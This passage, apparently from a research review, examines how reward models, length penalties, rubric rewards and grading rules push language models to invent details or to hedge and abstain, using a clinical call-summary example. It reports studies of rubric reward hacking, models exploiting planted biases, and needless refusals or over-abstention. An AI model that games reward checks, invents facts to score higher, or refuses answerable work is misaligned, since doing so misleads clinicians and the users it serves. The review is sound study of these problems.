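The newer models did worse than the old one in most of these comparisons, so this bias has persisted even as reward models have improved. The newer models also penalized hedging on questions they got wrong. On one set of general-knowledge questions, Skywork-Llama-8B scored the direct version of the correct answer above the hedged version 99.7% of the time when it identified the correct answer, and 98.6% when it didn't.

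The researchers also added "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to the answers. The level that a reward model scored highest should depend on whether it had got the question right. The correlation between that level and whether the model was right was 0.35 for the best reward model and about zero for the oldest.

The bias against hedged answers is fairly easy to reduce. Fein and colleagues compared the internal activity of five reward models on hedged and direct versions of the same answers. For each model, they found the direction in which the two versions differed on average and removed that component before the model computed its score. Hedging the correct answer then lowered accuracy by less than 2 points in three models and raised it slightly in the other two, including the older one. Average accuracy on a general test of reward models stayed at 70.1%.

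These questions differ from a clinical summary because each has a correct answer, whereas the recording of the cough call contains no correct dose. The nearest equivalent of the ideal ranking would put "dose not stated" first, "probably 10 mg" second and "10 mg" last. Fein and colleagues tested something like the comparison between the last two, and the reward models usually ranked them the wrong way round. The study didn't compare anything like "dose not stated" with "probably 10 mg". A reward model might also treat "the recording does not cover the dose" quite differently from "I'm not entirely sure", because the first is a definite statement about the recording and the second expresses a speaker's doubt.

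### When correcting one bias creates another

A developer who finds that a model writes too much can simply charge it for length. Lamparth and colleagues did this with a small Llama model. They used GRPO with a good reward model, and subtracted a penalty for every token:

$$R=R_{\text{reward model}}-\lambda\,\frac{\text{tokens}}{100}$$

They ran the training four times at each of three settings of $\lambda$. To measure confidence, they gave the trained models trivia questions and asked for a probability with each answer. These are the averages:

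| | No penalty ($\lambda=0$) | $\lambda=4$ | $\lambda=8$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer length in tokens | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy on multiple-choice questions | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Accuracy on trivia questions | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Calibration error | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |

Calibration error is the typical gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. The penalty shortened the answers, as intended, but the model got worse at open-ended questions and its confidence rose slightly. Training without the penalty left confidence and trivia accuracy unchanged, so the penalty caused the change. Lamparth and colleagues call this *reward bias substitution*, in which correcting one bias pushes training towards another. A developer who checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have considered the penalty a success.

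Overconfidence grew mostly because accuracy fell, as stated confidence rose by only 4 points. The size of that fall is uncertain, since the 95% interval for trivia accuracy at the highest penalty runs from 29% to 52%. The experiment also used only one 3-billion-parameter model and one reward model, so we shouldn't expect the same numbers elsewhere.

The suggested mechanism is still plausible. Hedges add tokens, so a length penalty discourages them, and the reward model already scored hedged answers lower. In the cough call, "10 mg" is shorter than "dose not recorded". The marked summary is 38 words longer than the unmarked one, or roughly 50 tokens, which would lower its reward by about 4 points at the highest penalty setting. If a hospital complains that notes are too long and a developer responds with a length penalty, the marks could be the first thing the model drops.

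The usual tests might not catch this. Developers tend to check a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers, but the model being trained soon writes answers unlike those in the set. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed from the fixed set alone can distinguish a successful correction from a substitution, even if the developer knows the true quality of every answer in it.

Their proof uses a simple case in which the reward is the sum of three features, which we can call length, confidence and quality. Removing length from the reward changes the other two averages in the trained model's answers by

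$$\Delta_{\text{confidence}}=-\frac{\Sigma_{12}}{\beta},\qquad \Delta_{\text{quality}}=-\frac{\Sigma_{13}}{\beta}$$

where $\Sigma_{12}$ is the covariance of length and confidence in the original model's answers, and $\Sigma_{13}$ is that of length and quality. If the original model's short answers tend to be its confident ones, $\Sigma_{12}$ is negative and the correction makes the model more confident. If its long answers tend to be its good ones, $\Sigma_{13}$ is positive and quality falls. Both covariances belong to the model in training, so a developer can't read them off a fixed collection of somebody else's answers.

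The remedy is to train the model and then measure several features of its writing. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published corrections for reward biases, and none of the papers reported enough to rule out substitution. Twelve measured an improvement after training but didn't report how the other features changed. For a summarizer, one of those features should be the number of gaps it marks.

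### Completeness

Many tasks have no single correct answer to check against, so developers increasingly score answers with a rubric, a checklist that a judge model applies. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied training with such rewards. Each criterion $k$ has a weight $w_k$, which is positive for something desirable and negative for something undesirable. The judge sets $g_k$ to 1 if the criterion holds for the answer and to 0 if it doesn't. The reward is

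$$R=\frac{\sum_{w_k>0}w_k\,g_k+\sum_{w_k<0}|w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k|w_k|}$$

so an answer earns points for including what it should and for avoiding what it shouldn't. The result always lies between 0 and 1.

In practice, most of the points are for including things. The researchers classified 12,956 criteria from 500 medical prompts. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a certain style, made up 90.2% of the weight. Those that guard against faults, such as false statements or invented eligibility criteria, made up 8.6%, and the rest fitted neither group. Even in HealthBench, a medical test with rubrics written by physicians, the split was 76.1% to 22.5%. Listing what a good answer contains is much easier than listing all the ways an answer could go wrong.

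Mahmoud and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on medical and science questions with these rubrics, using either a weak or a strong judge. They then had three leading models check the results. Guided by the rubrics, the three models preferred the strongly judged medical model's answers to the original model's on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubrics, the same three models preferred the original on 78.4%. They also rated the answers from 1 to 7:

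| | Original model | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Only completeness improved. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters, and the number of incorrect claims rose with it.

The fall in factual correctness may not mean that the model made more errors per sentence. Scores depended largely on the number of errors, with a 5 for one or two and a 1 for five or more, so an answer nearly three times as long would score lower even if the same share of its claims were wrong. In a separate analysis of how answers to the same prompt changed during training, those that met more of the inclusion criteria contained more incorrect claims, but the share of claims that were incorrect was no higher. The additional errors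 still matter to a doctor reading a note, who can be misled by any one false sentence.

The researchers didn't retrain the model with rebalanced rubrics, and they describe the link between the weights and the decline as a correlation. The decline was smaller when they tested the trained model on HealthBench prompts, but the model hadn't trained on HealthBench's more balanced rubrics, so the comparison can't show that such rubrics help.

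Judges also make mistakes, and a model in training learns to benefit from them. With the weak judge, the three leading models unanimously rejected 39% of the medical model's newly gained credit near the start of training and 65% near the end. With the strong judge, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%.

Of the 53,447 wrongly credited criteria, 34.6% involved an error that Mahmoud and colleagues call "implicit-as-explicit", in which the judge gives credit for something the answer doesn't state. In about half of these cases, the judge had inferred the missing claim from context. For example, if a rubric asks why the caller takes lisinopril, a summary that says only "takes lisinopril" should get no credit, but a judge that infers high blood pressure may give it the point anyway. In the other cases, the main claim was there but a required reason, contrast or qualifier was missing. A judge that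 makes this mistake may give "hypertension" and "probably hypertension" the same credit.

This error could make a summary that leaves a gap unmarked score better than one that marks it. Because the silent summary doesn't mention allergies, a judge looking for the caller's allergy status may conclude that there are none and give credit. The judge can hardly do so with the marked summary, which notes that the recording doesn't cover allergies.

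### A rubric for the cough call

Suppose a developer scores summaries of the cough call on nine criteria worth 1 point each. Eight are for including the cough, how long it has lasted, whether there is a fever, the medicine, its dose, allergies, examination findings and the test advised. The ninth requires that the summary make no unsupported claims. The recording supports five of the first eight, because it contains nothing on the dose, allergies or an examination.

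| Summary | Items included | No unsupported claims | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fills the three gaps | 8 | 0 | 8/9 |
| Marks the three gaps | 5 | 1 | 6/9 |
| Leaves them out silently | 5 | 1 | 6/9 |

Inventing three facts loses one point and gains three. The lead of 2/9 is slightly more than the 0.2 that turned even odds into 7 to 1 in the earlier example.

Raising the weight of the last criterion to $w$ gives the summary with invented facts a score of $8/(8+w)$ and the other two $(5+w)/(8+w)$, so the other two score higher only if $w$ is greater than 3. In general, $w$ has to exceed the number of gaps in the recording, and a developer who uses one rubric for every call doesn't know that number in advance.

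With three gaps and eight items, the last criterion would need more than 27% of the total weight. If the weights followed the proportions in Mahmoud's rubrics, $w$ would be about 0.8, and a model would gain by filling even a single gap. With HealthBench's proportions, $w$ would be about 2.4. A model would then lose by inventing one or two facts but gain by inventing all three, because the criterion is all or nothing and the second and third inventions add no penalty. Penalizing each unsupported claim separately would fix that. These estimates of $w$ are on the high side, since the 8.6% and 22.5% cover every kind of fault, not just unsupported claims.

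The penalty also applies only when the judge detects the invented details. If it detects them half the time, the expected penalty is halved and $w$ must exceed 6.

Changing the weight of the ninth criterion can't make a summary that marks gaps outscore one that hides them, because both avoid unsupported claims. The developer has to change the other criteria. "States the dose" could become "states the dose given in the recording, or notes that the recording doesn't give one", and the criteria for allergies and the examination could change in the same way. The summary that marks gaps would then score 9/9 and the one that hides them 6/9. The summary with invented details would score 5/9 if the judge checks the recording, or 8/9 if it doesn't check and accepts any dose. Scoring rules that give credit for abstention, which the next section discusses, apply the same idea to whole answers.

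Experiments suggest that a model in training would often learn to invent details if doing so raised its score. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted known biases in a rubric score, such as a bonus for praising one's own answer or for using certain words. In six of eight settings, the model learned to collect the bonus while its score without the bonus stalled or fell. This took between 68 and 478 training steps, and happened sooner if the rewarded feature already tended to appear in good answers.

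Stating a dose is that kind of feature. In a complete recording, somebody usually mentions the dose, and a good summary includes it. Training mostly on complete recordings would therefore rightly reward a summarizer for stating a dose, and the summarizer could easily go on to state one when the recording doesn't include it.

### Rubrics for questions that the evidence can't answer

The closest test of this problem is *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026). Each of its 169 tasks includes a small set of documents and a question worded to elicit a definite answer. The documents don't support one, and no other sources are allowed, so answering honestly means acknowledging the gap or conflict in the evidence. Each task also lists permitted and prohibited claims.

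The researchers asked eleven models to write a rubric for each task, without telling them that the question was unanswerable. Claude Opus 5 then read the rubric and wrote an answer designed to score as high as possible. A judge scored this answer and a prepared honest one. The rubric failed if the designed answer broke the rules on what it could claim and still scored at least as high as the honest one.

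One question asked for the probability that ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes, as a single percentage with no hedging. According to the documents, there were no trials on preventing infection, and the evidence on hospital patients was of very low certainty. Claude Sonnet's rubric gave full marks on one criterion for "0.0%" because there were no trials. This applied the closed-world rule again, treating an untested effect as one that never occurs. An answer of 0.0% scored 100 out of 100, while the honest answer, that no probability could be estimated, scored 36.

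Qin and colleagues made a similar mistake at first. Their list of rules for a task on vitamin D accepted the answer that vitamin D does not reduce mortality, although the evidence was merely insufficient. They corrected the list, but if people designing a test for this error can make it, a developer writing hundreds of rubrics for clinical notes probably will too.

On the 150 tasks that all eleven models attempted, between 8% and 26% of the rubrics failed, depending on the model that wrote them. The rates were much higher where the problem was a lack of evidence, as in the cough call. For three Claude models, 52% to 60% of those rubrics failed, though there were only 25 such tasks. Rubrics for questions with a false premise never failed, perhaps because a contradiction in the documents is easier to spot than missing information.

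A general instruction to reward faithful use of the evidence and penalize overclaiming helped only somewhat. On the 45 hardest tasks, it cut the failure rate from 67% to 49% for Claude Sonnet 5 and from 36% to 22% for Claude Opus 5, but only the drop for Sonnet 5 was clearly larger than chance. Rubrics built from the lists of permitted and prohibited claims never failed. That comparison is partly circular, because the same lists determined what counted as a violation, but it suggests that a rubric can protect an honest answer if its author knows where the gaps in the record are.

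The failure rates also depend on which model checks the answers. Qin and colleagues had three models check the same answers to the hardest tasks for violations, using the same rubrics, and the violation rates were 33%, 67% and 76%.

The study offers some evidence that training on rubrics could reward invented answers when records are incomplete. It shows that rubrics written for a closed record often score an invented answer at least as high as an honest one. However, the tasks were questions rather than summaries, and many called for an answer more forcefully than a clinical template would. The model writing the answers was also told to exploit the rubric, and nobody trained a model on these rubrics to see what it would learn.

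A smaller experiment without an attacker points the other way. Claude Sonnet wrote five ordinary answers to each of 18 of the hardest tasks without seeing the scoring rubric, which Claude Opus had written. The researchers then picked the highest-scoring answer to each task. These answers broke the rules in 28% of the tasks, compared with 44% for answers picked at random, so selecting by rubric score favoured honesty here. The highest-scoring answer was honest in all 13 tasks where Sonnet had written at least one honest answer, and in the other five there was none to pick. However, picking once from five answers is a much weaker test than thousands of training steps, which change what the model writes.

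## Can models withhold a claim when the evidence runs out?

Language models often detect that information is missing but answer anyway. Instructions and training can make them withhold more answers, including some that would have been correct. Nearly all of the evidence comes from questions with a single answer, whereas a summary makes many claims.

### When a claim is worth making

Suppose that a right claim is worth 1 to the reader, silence is worth 0, and a wrong claim costs $k$. A claim that has probability $p$ of being right is then worth $p-k(1-p)$ on average, which beats silence only if

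$$p>\frac{k}{1+k}$$

If wrong claims carry no penalty, any guess is worth making. If the penalty equals the gain from a right claim, a claim is worth making only when its probability of being right exceeds 0.5. That threshold rises to 0.75 when the penalty is 3 times the gain, 0.9 when it is 9 times, and 0.99 when it is 99 times.

Marking a claim as inferred lowers the confidence needed to include it, because a marked error does less harm. Suppose a correct claim in a clinical note earns 1 point, an unmarked error loses 9 because the doctor acts on it, and a marked error loses 1 because the doctor checks it first. The confidence needed then falls from 0.9 to 0.5. If there is an 80% chance that the caller in the cough call takes lisinopril for high blood pressure, writing "hypertension" without a mark scores 0.8 − 9 × 0.2 = −1 on average, while writing "probably for high blood pressure (inferred)"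 scores 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6.

The lower bar applies only while the claim keeps its mark. If people copying the note drop the mark one time in four, the average penalty for an error is 3 and the bar rises to 0.75. A correct marked claim may also be worth less than 1, because checking it takes time. If it is worth 0.5, the bar is 0.67 even when the mark is never dropped.

The rule determines whether a summary includes an inference. An inference does not become an observation, however far its probability exceeds the threshold. For example, the probability that a doctor prescribed the caller's tablets would easily exceed 0.9, but the summary should still label this as inferred.

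The rule can also give a bad answer when the record contains nothing to infer from. With the figures used earlier for drug allergies, the silence in the call leaves a 9.5% chance that the caller has one. "No allergies" would then be right 90.5% of the time, which just clears the bar of 0.9. One problem is that 9 is far too low a cost for an error that could lead to a dangerous prescription. The other is that silence isn't the only alternative to guessing. "Allergies not discussed" is certain to be true, and if that is worth $v$ to the doctor, a guess is better only if

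$$p>\frac{k+v}{1+k}$$

With $k=9$ and $v=0.5$, the bar is 0.95, and the guess does not meet it. An unmarked gap that misleads the doctor would make $v$ negative and lower the bar, so guessing is more often the better choice for a summarizer that cannot mark gaps.

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

In 2025, Kalai and colleagues compared language models to students taking a hard exam, who guess when they are unsure because a blank earns nothing. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) develops the argument. Most tests of language models grade each answer as right or wrong and count "I don't know" as wrong. In the terms above, $k$ is zero, so any guess that might be right raises the expected score.

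Kalai and colleagues give the example of SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answers almost all of them and gets more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini often declines to answer and makes far fewer errors, but o4-mini scores slightly higher on accuracy alone. Kalai and colleagues reviewed popular tests and found that the vast majority grade only on accuracy. They therefore doubt that adding a few hallucination tests would make much difference, and want the main tests to change instead.

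They also explain why there are facts that a model can only guess. In a simplified setting, they prove that a newly trained model's error rate on arbitrary facts is at least roughly the share of those facts that appear exactly once in its training text. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, because birthdays follow no pattern it could learn. The caller's dose of lisinopril is even harder, because it probably appears nowhere in the training text. But this limit doesn't excuse an invented dose in a summary, because the summarizer can check whether the transcript mentions one.

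The proposed remedy is to state the scoring rule in the question, for example that abstaining earns 75% of the credit for a right answer. That creates the same incentive as a penalty of 3 for errors. Kalai and colleagues tested how this would affect a developer's choices, using Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered SimpleQA with and without a safeguard that made it answer twice and abstain if the answers disagreed. With ordinary questions, the safeguard reduced both errors and accuracy in all four models, so a developer trying to maximize accuracy would reject it. With the rule stated, the safeguard improved every model's score at every penalty. At a penalty of zero, where abstaining makes no sense, the safeguard picked the better of the two answers.

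Without the safeguard, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9. They would have done better by never answering.

Right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing because abstaining never earns a point. It is less certain how much of the guessing in current models this grading causes. Kalai and colleagues plausibly argue that developers use these scores to choose data, designs and training methods. However, their experiment compared ways of using finished models and didn't train any models under different scoring rules.

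### Noticing a gap and acting on it

A model that fills a gap may have missed it, or may have noticed it and carried on. *AbstentionBench* (2025) mostly measured whether models abstained in the end. According to *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026), AbstentionBench found that heavy training in reasoning can make models worse at abstaining. The open and closed models that Gu, Li and colleagues tested did well on complete questions but abstained on only 18.6% to 41.4% of questions that lacked necessary information.

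Gu and colleagues then tested how often two open models that write out their reasoning before answering would identify a gap in a question, and how often they would withhold an answer. The questions were mostly mathematics problems with a missing premise, together with history, science and medical diagnosis questions from *AbstentionBench*. A judge model checked whether the reasoning mentioned the gap and whether the final answer withheld. The DeepSeek model mentioned the gap in 45% of cases but withheld an answer in only 19%. For the Qwen model, the figures were 53% and 21%. When the reasoning mentioned a gap, the model still answered about 60% of the time. In the cough call, such a model would reason that no dose was given and that 10 mg is common, then write "10 mg daily" in the note.

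They tried three remedies. The first was a prompt to check first whether the model had all the necessary information. The second was ordinary reinforcement learning on a mixture of complete and incomplete questions. The third, Judge-Then-Solve, trained the model to write a verdict of "answerable" or "unanswerable" before attempting a solution, and to stop if it was "unanswerable".

| Model and method | Noticed the gap | Withheld | Still answered complete questions |
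|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, original | 45.3% | 18.6% | 100% |
| DeepSeek, told to check first | 56.5% | 52.7% | 99.6% |
| DeepSeek, ordinary training | 64.7% | 52.7% | 99.4% |
| DeepSeek, Judge-Then-Solve | 88.7% | 88.5% | 92.4% |
| Qwen, original | 52.9% | 21.1% | 100% |
| Qwen, told to check first | 72.8% | 65.8% | 98.8% |
| Qwen, ordinary training | 69.4% | 63.6% | 99.0% |
| Qwen, Judge-Then-Solve | 72.9% | 72.4% | 94.7% |

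Judge-Then-Solve made the models act on nearly every gap they noticed. But they also declined 5% to 8% of the complete questions, and their accuracy on those questions fell from 91.8% to 86.8% for DeepSeek and from 97.5% to 93.4% for Qwen. For Qwen, the prompt alone gave most of the benefit, with slightly higher accuracy (94.0%) than the training. This fits the earlier finding that one sentence of instruction can almost stop gap-filling. Qwen also noticed no more gaps after the training than with the prompt, so its remaining failures were mostly gaps it didn't notice. The researchers ran each kind of training only once, so small differences in the table may be chance.

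The size of the rewards matters too. Judge-Then-Solve mainly paid 1 for a right answer or a justified abstention, 0 for a wrong answer, and −1 for abstaining on a complete question. Let $u$ be the chance that the question is unanswerable and $c$ the chance of a right answer if it isn't. Abstaining then pays only if

$$u>\frac{1+c}{2+c}$$

which lies between a half and two thirds. These rewards teach a model to withhold only when something is more likely missing than not. A clinical summarizer should probably withhold much sooner.

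Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked for the same failure inside ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They used questions that have no definite answer, questions about a passage that doesn't contain the answer, and questions with a necessary document removed. Before a model wrote its first word, they compared its scores for the most likely token to begin an answer and the most likely token to begin an abstention. The higher score predicted whether the model would answer or abstain in 97.6% of cases.

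This margin helped distinguish answerable questions from unanswerable ones. In a random pair with one of each, it was higher for the answerable question 81% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Even so, the models leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% for the best model to 41% for the worst. They also leaned towards abstaining on 32% of the answerable ones.

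Nguyen and colleagues then switched parts of each network on and off to find the ones that affected this choice, typically about 5% of all components. The parts that promoted answering tended to act in earlier layers than those that promoted abstaining, which were often too weak to reverse the choice. But removing the parts that promoted answering turned many abstentions into answers, because those parts also help the model distinguish answerable questions from unanswerable ones.

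Making a model more hesitant in general mostly replaces one kind of error with another. When the researchers amplified the parts of the model that promote abstaining, by up to three times, unjustified answers fell from 29.6% to 19.7% but needless abstentions rose from 32.0% to 41.5%. A small separate program that read the signals from these parts raised the share of right decisions from 69.2% to 81.4% and cut needless abstentions from 32% to 13%. The models therefore contained information that their final choice didn't use. The program needs labelled examples and access to the model's internals, so the company that makes a scribe could add it, but a hospital that buys one usually couldn't.

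In one of these two studies, the models withheld an answer on about 20% of unanswerable questions, while in the other they leaned toward withholding on about 73%. The studies used different questions, models and measurements, so neither figure is an estimate of how often a given summarizer would withhold a claim.

### Confidence is not the same as evidence

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models use their own confidence to decide when to abstain. The researchers gave four models 1,000 factual questions with four options each and recorded the probability each model assigned to its choice. They then asked the same questions with a fifth option to decline. For GPT-4o, each extra 10 percentage points of confidence in the first round lowered the chance of declining in the second by about 12 points. Confidence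 had about ten times the effect of question difficulty or the other factors they measured.

To show that confidence causes the choice to answer or abstain, the researchers altered it in one of the models, Gemma 3 27B. They compared the model's internal activity on 25 questions it was confident about with its activity on 25 it was unsure about, then added or subtracted the difference while it responded to 500 other questions. The share it declined ranged from 66.5% with confidence turned down to 7.0% with confidence turned up, compared with 28.2% without any change. Accuracy on the questions it did answer changed much less, from 59.2% to 53.7%. A developer can therefore change how often a model abstains without making it much better at choosing when to abstain.

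GPT-4o chose poorly which questions to decline. It got 63.7% of the questions right when it had to answer. With the option to decline, it got 30.0% right and 13.4% wrong and declined the rest. Out of every 100 questions, it gave up about 34 right answers to avoid about 23 wrong ones. Under the threshold rule, that is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does more than about 1.5 times as much harm as a right answer does good. The prompt probably made GPT-4o too cautious, since it included a warning that some questions might have no correct option, although all of them had one.

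These questions tested doubt about general knowledge, but a summarizer has to identify what the transcript contains. A model could be fairly confident that a patient on lisinopril takes 10 mg, because that dose is common, even if the caller never mentioned a dose. It could also be unsure about an unfamiliar drug even though the caller spelled out its name. Confidence is useful for grading inferences, such as how likely it is that the patient has high blood pressure, but the model has to check the transcript to find out whether the caller mentioned a dose.

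Results from a clinical test are worse, but the test's design makes them hard to interpret. In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) took 500 multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance exams and replaced the correct option in each with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". Every model chose this option in fewer than 40% of cases.

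| Model | Chose "insufficient information" | Wrong with over 80% stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 42.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 36.8% | 42.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 23.8% | 76.0% |
| GPT-5 | 19.2% | 18.6% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 15.6% | 82.8% |

All five models are now old. The newest, GPT-5, came out in August 2025, a year before the study, and developers have released several generations since.

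The questions also gave enough information to answer them. Somebody who knew the answer would have seen that the right option was missing, which is different from having too little information, and the test had no option for saying so. This may be why GPT-5 did worse than GPT-4o here, although it was the most accurate of the five on the original questions. When the right option was missing, GPT-5's average stated confidence fell from 81% to 69%, while GPT-4o's fell only from 91% to 86%. GPT-5 may have detected the problem and had no accurate way to report it. A clinical form that offers "yes", "no" and "unclear" for allergies, but not "nobody asked", would have the same flaw.

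### Training models to withhold

The threshold rule can serve directly as a training reward. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, gave models 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and $-\lambda$ for a wrong answer. They call the method Reinforced Hesitation. It works on problems with answers that software can check, so it avoids reward models and their dislike of hedging. On hard competition mathematics problems, a small Qwen model gave these results:

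| Penalty in training | Right | Wrong | Withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\lambda=0$ | 88.6% | 11.4% | almost none |
| $\lambda=1$ | 87.6% | 6.25% | about 6% |
| $\lambda=10$ | about 63% | 2.75% | 34.4% |

In the first step, the model lost one right answer per hundred problems and avoided five wrong ones. When the penalty rose from 1 to 10, the model lost about seven right answers for every further error it avoided. That is still worthwhile if an error really does ten times as much harm as a right answer does good, but a developer who chose 10 just to be safe would lose many right answers needlessly.

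High penalties can also make training go wrong. On logic puzzles, a model trained with a penalty of 20 ended up never answering. Another, trained with a penalty of 10, abstained on 97% of the easy puzzles early in training before that rate fell to about 10%, so stopping training too early could have produced a model that answered almost none of them.

Mohamadi and colleagues suggest asking again when a model declines to answer, because a second attempt may succeed. On the logic puzzles, allowing up to 64 attempts raised the share of right answers from 77.5% to 92.5% for the model with a penalty of 1, and cut abstentions from 19.5% to 0.5%. Retrying is sensible for puzzles, which always have a solution, but it would be a bad approach to the cough call. That recording contains no dose, so a doctor who kept pressing "regenerate" until the blank disappeared could only replace a correct "not recorded"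 with an invented dose.

"I don't know" is also less useful in a summary than a statement of what is missing. Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026), in *Abstain-R1*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model to give both. One of their questions asks for $x^2+y$ but defines only $x$. The model received a reward of 0.3 for declining to answer such a question and another 0.7 if it correctly named what was missing. It lost 1 for declining a question that it could have answered.

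| Version | Declined unanswerable questions | Also named what was missing | Needlessly declined | Right on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 9.4% | 0.6% | 18.8% | 48.8% |
| Original, with five examples in the prompt | 59.2% | 44.4% | 23.2% | 50.4% |
| Abstain-R1 | 68.1% | 55.1% | 20.4% | 57.2% |
| No penalty for declining needlessly | 82.4% | 63.8% | 36.2% | 46.1% |
| No unanswerable questions in training | 4.4% | 3.1% | 0.5% | 67.5% |

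Abstain-R1 was more accurate than the original model and refused needlessly barely more often. The last row gives a fairer comparison, with a model trained without the unanswerable questions. That model almost never declined needlessly and got 10 points more of the answerable questions right than Abstain-R1. Teaching the model to withhold therefore sacrificed much of the accuracy it could have gained from training. As with Qwen, prompting achieved much of the same effect. Five examples, one of them unanswerable, brought the untrained model most of the way to Abstain-R1's performance on the unanswerable questions.

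If a summarizer withheld claims needlessly, its "not recorded" marks would be unreliable. Suppose a note should cover ten details and the recording contains seven. A summarizer with Abstain-R1's rates would mark two of the three missing details as "not recorded", along with one or two that the caller gave. About 40% of those marks would be wrong. This is an illustration rather than a forecast, because a larger model would probably do better and checking a transcript is easier than many of the test questions.

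### Stating the cost of an error

A single confidence threshold isn't enough for a whole clinical note, because recording the wrong allergy does more harm than recording the wrong hobby. Training a separate model for each error penalty is hardly practical. The obvious alternative is to state the penalty in the prompt, as Kalai and colleagues propose.

Studies disagree on whether telling models how answers will be scored makes them abstain more. Mohamadi and colleagues told 11 leading models of 2025 that they would lose up to 100 points for a wrong answer, on school mathematics, medical exams and graduate-level science questions. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time and still got more than 10% of the answers wrong. In Kalai and colleagues' experiment, four models abstained more as the threshold rose. That experiment used mostly newer models and more obscure questions, which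 may explain the difference. It also described the rule as credit for abstaining rather than as a penalty, but a small check with penalties gave similar results.

Kumaran and colleagues told models to answer only if their confidence exceeded a stated percentage. Abstentions rose with that percentage, but GPT-4o was far more cautious than instructed. When the threshold was about 46% and its confidence in an answer was 80%, it was as likely to decline as to answer. Gemma barely reacted to the same prompt, so the researchers tried 20 rewordings and used the one that worked best.

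The most direct test of the proposal is *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026), which used Kalai's wording on 12 versions of four small open models. At a threshold of 0.75, the models abstained on 20% of the questions. When Moon added a line telling them to reply with only the answer or "I abstain", that rose to 91%. The models responded to the option to abstain but did not follow the threshold. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.9 should have increased abstention, but abstention fell by 5.5 percentage points without the added line and only slightly, by 0.8 points, with it.

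Moon also told the models how likely an answer was to be right and asked whether to give it, so they didn't have to judge their own answers. The models averaged 0.037 on a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold. So a summarizer that abstains a lot when told to "only include claims you are 90% sure of" may not be applying the 90% threshold at all.

Training on stated thresholds helped only partly. Moon trained one model with thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9, and it then answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at 0.3, where it should have answered more. Training with four thresholds put the answer rates in the right order. In both cases, adding "Keep your reply to a few words" undid most of the caution. At a threshold of 0.75, the first model went from answering 1% of questions to answering more than 93%. Requests for brevity are common in prompts for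 clinical notes, so a vendor should test the complete prompt, not just the line about uncertainty. Mohamadi and colleagues also found a limited effect when they trained a single model with the penalty stated in each question. Its abstention rate varied by 8 percentage points across penalties, compared with 34 for separately trained models.

Ordinary code can apply the threshold instead. Moon asked each model whether its answer was correct, used questions with known answers to convert its response into a realistic probability, and let a program decide whether to release the answer. At a threshold of 0.5, the program released answers to 46% of the questions, and 71% of those answers were right. At 0.75 it released 17%, of which 82% were right, and at 0.9 it released 4%, of which 89% were right. The conversion didn't always work on new material. When Moon fitted it on one set of trivia questions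 and applied it to a set about more obscure subjects, the results at 0.75 were worse than never answering. A hospital would therefore need to fit the conversion on checked examples from its own notes.

Moon's models had at most 32 billion parameters, and most had 8 billion or fewer. Leading models may follow stated thresholds better, as Kalai's results suggest. For a clinical note, it still seems safer to have the model list what supports each claim and have code apply the threshold, similar to Vera Zúñiga's method for risk scores.

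### Many claims in one summary

In these tests, a model abstains by giving no answer, but a summarizer has to apply the threshold to each claim separately. Right-or-wrong grading is also a poor fit for summaries because, as Kalai and colleagues point out, it gives no credit to an answer that leaves out a doubtful detail.

If each error is penalized separately, the rule doesn't depend on the summary's length, and each claim needs to clear the threshold for its own $k$. But the summary as a whole can still be likely to contain an error. If a note has 20 claims, each with a 95% chance of being right, every claim clears a threshold of 0.9, but the chance that the whole note is right is only $0.95^{20}$, or about 36%, if errors are independent. For a 90% chance of an error-free note, each claim would need about a 99.5% chance of being right.

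That might suggest judging the whole note at once, but doing so creates a bad incentive. Suppose a note with any error costs $K$, however many errors it contains, and let $q$ be the chance that everything else in the note is right. An extra claim now does harm only if it introduces the first error, so it's worth adding if

$$p>\frac{Kq}{1+Kq}$$

With $K=9$ and an otherwise perfect note, the bar is 0.9. If the rest of the note consists of those 20 claims, $q$ is 0.36 and the bar drops to 0.76. The worse the note already is, the more a model gains by guessing. An all-or-nothing criterion in a rubric has the same flaw, and the fix is again to penalize each error.

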